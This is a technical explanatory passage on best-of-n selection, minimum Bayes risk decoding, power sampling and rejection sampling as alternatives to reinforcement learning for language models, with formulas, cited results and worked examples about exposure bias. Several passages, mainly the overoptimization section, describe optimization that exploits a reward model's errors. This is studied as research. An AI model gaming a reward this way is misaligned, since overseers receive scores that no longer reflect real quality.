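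## Selecting among samples instead of retraining the model

Developers can benefit from a reward model without retraining the language model if the reward model is better at judging responses than the language model is at writing them. They sample several responses from the language model and show the user the one that the reward model ranks highest. This method, called best-of-n, doesn't change the language model's next-token probabilities after SFT. Its gains therefore can't come from training the model on its own prefixes, which makes it a useful comparison for reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

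### How far selection moves the output

For a prompt $x$, the model samples $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independently, and the user gets

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{i}\; r(x,y_i).$$

Suppose 30% of a model's responses are good and the scorer always recognizes a good one. Best-of-4 fails only if all four samples are bad, which has probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so it succeeds 76% of the time.

The model doesn't change, but the distribution of responses that users see does. Stiennon and colleagues give its KL divergence from the model's own distribution:

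$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given one. For ordinary samples, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies a response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, which equals $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$.

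The formula gives 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm) for $n=4$ and 3.2 for $n=64$. It assumes that no two responses tie, but the scorer in our example only separates good from bad. If it picks at random among tied responses, the exact figure is 0.45. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites work showing that the formula is an upper bound.

In this example, best-of-4 produces the same distribution as ideal preference fine-tuning. If good responses get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, the exact solution of the preference fine-tuning objective multiplies the odds of a good response by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise from 3:7 to about 3.2:1, which is a 76% chance of a good response, the same as with best-of-4.

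Best-of-n selection can discard responses in which mistakes compounded, even though it doesn't teach the model to avoid or repair them. The earlier model that errs on one token in 1,000 and never recovers makes a mistake in 9.5% of its 100-token responses, but four independent responses would all contain a mistake only about once in 12,000 sets. If best-of-n matches reinforcement learning, then training on the model's own prefixes was not necessary for the gain, but the SFT model's faults could still have come from exposure bias.

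Response length could help separate the two explanations. With this model, all four samples in best-of-4 would contain a mistake 16% of the time at 1,000 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, you would need about 100 samples for an even chance of getting one without a mistake. A model that had learned to recover would not need more samples for longer responses. If reinforcement learning works by correcting exposure bias, its lead over best-of-n should grow with length. The comparisons that follow don't test this.

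### The same reward model, with and without training

Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO on Reddit summaries. They report, without giving figures, that labelers judged the two to be of similar quality at the same average reward, though PPO had moved further from the SFT model. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, after which each summary needs only one sample. Best-of-n skips that training but generates and scores $n$ samples for each summary.

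Selection did better than reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), where GPT-3 models answered questions by browsing the web. Both methods used the same reward model, and the answering models had 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are leads of 0.75 and 0.32, so reinforcement learning gained less than half as much. But each best-of-64 answer required 64 rounds of browsing and writing.

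Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to handle its own prefixes in a way that selection can't replace, the combination should have done clearly better. Nakano and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the result, though. Both methods exploit the same flaws in the reward model, and reinforcement learning makes samples less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

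They also give two reasons why selection may have had an unfair advantage. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model had been trained mostly on outputs from SFT models and best-of-n. They also found that tuning the SFT model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning, which matters for any estimate of what preference fine-tuning adds.

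To measure what happens when optimization goes too far, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against each proxy. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fit the gold scores:

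$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Both scores rise and then fall as the model exploits the proxy's errors. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to make the same progress, so comparing the methods at equal KL would be misleading. At equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n, but reached a higher peak. That extra gain could come from better handling of the model's own prefixes, or from finding responses too rare to turn up among $n$ samples.

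A newer study considers how much preference data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as independent draws whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a method has learned from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$, its gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

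where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When data isn't the limit, the bound for best-of-4 is $1.13\sigma$, and a perfect scorer would gain $1.03\sigma$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, only more comparisons can raise the bound.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. Their theory doesn't include tokens, prefixes or response lengths, so exposure bias doesn't affect the predicted gain. But they tested only best-of-n and a related way of reweighting responses by their scores, so we don't know whether the curve would fit the gains from reinforcement learning as well.

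### Scorers that use no preferences

Researchers can also measure how much the preference information contributes by keeping the samples fixed and changing the scorer. For questions with short answers, the simplest alternative scorer is majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. Like sharpening, it tends to help when the model's most probable answer is right and hurt when that answer is wrong.

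Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends this idea to free text. From a set $S$ of $n$ samples, it picks the one most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in S}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'\in S} u(y,y').$$

The similarity $u$ might be BLEU. Majority vote is the special case where $u$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Minimum risk training, by contrast, compares samples with a human reference and changes the model.

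Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the sample with the highest average similarity to the others. Suppose a translation model writes two translations of a sentence that have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and a hallucination that has a similarity of 0.1 to both. The average is 0.35 for each translation and 0.1 for the hallucination, so the method does not choose the hallucination even if it is the most probable of the three. It can remove compounding errors without any preference data as long as the errors differ from sample to sample, but it keeps a fault that most samples share.

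A third option is to pick the sample the model gives the highest probability. This favors short responses, because each additional token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one, and it can bring back the beam search problem from translation. Averaging the log probability over tokens reduces the bias toward short responses.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well such measures agree with people. On pairs of summaries from their human-feedback models, log probability agreed with labelers at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, while their reward models agreed 62% of the time. When they used best-of-$n$ to select summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and a much lower level than when a reward model selected them. The same SFT model wrote the candidates in both cases, so the difference must come from the scorer. Preference information therefore helped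 without changing how the model continued its own text.

A preference-trained model can score its own samples, and Swamy and colleagues found that this improved their offline DPO model. A larger $n$ doesn't always help, because it also makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

### Better sampling from a base model

Likelihood is a more useful guide in mathematics and programming. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether it could replace reinforcement learning in these fields. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole responses from a sharpened distribution proportional to $p(y\mid x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$.

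Lowering the temperature to $1/4$ differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. At the lower temperature, it starts with "a" only 16% of the time, since "b" is the more likely first letter. With power sampling, it starts with "a" 61% of the time, since "ab" is the most likely complete text.

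Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution exactly, so the sampler approximates it. It generates a block of 192 tokens, then tries ten revisions. For each one, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and randomly keeps or rejects the new version, favoring versions to which the model assigns higher probability. Then it starts the next block. On MATH500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

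These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that has had no SFT. HumanEval tests programming.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 5.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 8.6% |
| GRPO, trained on math | 74.0% | 56.1% | 7.6% |

Power sampling achieved 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, and lowering the temperature alone achieved 54%. Power sampling's rewriting step can replace a bad prefix, which a model that only appends tokens can't do, so some of the benefit may come from undoing early mistakes.

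Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such samplers don't reach the distribution they aim for and work mainly by keeping high-probability text. Among the methods they examined was *Power-SMC* (2026), which is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler at similar accuracy. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.6%, compared with 70.0% for a simple variant of best-of-n that copied the four most probable of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) calls best-of-n "still a strong baseline", while *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) reports beating it with the same number of generated tokens.

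Talwar and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning with log probability as the reward, so their recent work compares selection and training with the same scorer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 73.1% | 35.9% | 38.9% | 29.1% |
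| Best-of-n by log probability | 75.9% | 36.5% | 43.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on log probability | 78.4% | 41.0% | 43.6% | 29.2% |

Training beat best-of-n selection for the Qwen model and roughly tied with it for Phi. When trained, the Qwen base model collapsed into giving answers that were far too short. Selection avoided that failure because it could choose only among responses the model had already written.

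### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

On harder problems, sharpening falls well short of reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, and more of its responses ended in repetition or never reached an answer. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the GRPO gain for three models. This is lower than Karan and Du's figure partly because the baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, which gave it some of the benefit of sharpening.

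Zhang and colleagues then generated text with the base model but substituted the GRPO model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised AIME accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the GRPO gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual first word, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

These results are relevant to exposure bias because the base model, which had never trained on its own text, wrote 96% of the tokens in responses nearly as accurate as the GRPO model's. It could evidently continue such text well after a few good token choices. The first word is especially strong evidence because only the prompt precedes it, so the model had made no earlier mistake to recover from. Later substitutions contributed more than the opening, and some of them may have corrected mistakes. Simple rules for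 inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of these later substitutions.

### Success over many attempts

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts, also shows what the model could already do. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected value for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect scorer.

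Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

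An invented example shows how both results can hold. A base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solves both almost every time, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they tested made existing solutions more frequent but added no new ones. To guard against lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and for most of these problems they found at least one valid solution. They also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already probable under the base model, but some of the evidence for this comes from only two contest problems. Their main conclusion also depends on the training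 method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both one and 256 attempts, but its method uses guidance from a teacher, which adds information that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have.

The high scores at large $k$ mean that a model can sometimes reach a correct solution by continuing its own text, without having trained on such text. They don't show that it can recover from a mistake, because the successful attempts may be the ones without mistakes.

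### How far this carries over to human preferences

A checker can tell with near certainty whether a final answer is right, and in mathematics a model's high-probability answers are often correct. Neither holds for human preferences. Karan and Du's only open-ended test was AlpacaEval, where power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate by 1.5 points. For Phi-3.5-mini, lowering the temperature alone did slightly better than power sampling. Their GRPO models had been trained on mathematics, so beating them on AlpacaEval doesn't show that power sampling can match preference fine-tuning. One round of offline DPO raised Zephyr-7B's win rate on the same test by 12.7 points, from a similar starting point.

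The finding about selection carries over better than the finding about likelihood. WebGPT's best-of-64 results show that a model's samples can include answers that people judge much better than its usual ones, but finding those answers required a scorer trained on preferences.

### What training on the selected samples adds

Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected responses, as Meta did for early versions of *Llama 2*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this rejection sampling. The main practical benefit is that the model needs fewer samples per answer. If training worked perfectly, the model in our first example would succeed 76% of the time with one sample instead of four.

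Repeating the process also makes selection more efficient. A second round of best-of-4 would start from the model that succeeds 76% of the time and raise its success rate to $1-0.24^4 = 99.7\%$, the same as best-of-16 from the original model. Two rounds use eight samples instead of the 16 needed in a single step, and three rounds use 12 instead of 64. Online preference fine-tuning gets the same benefit when it discovers rare responses through fresh samples, and this benefit doesn't depend on exposure bias.

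Rejection sampling can also correct exposure bias. Suppose a model writes a false sum in 10 of every 100 bills and corrects it in two of those 10. Keeping only the bills with the right total leaves 92, two of which contain a correction. A model that matched these 92 exactly would write a false sum in 2.2% of bills instead of 10%, and would always correct it. A real model is likely to learn to avoid mistakes more reliably than to correct them, because only two of the 92 examples show a correction.
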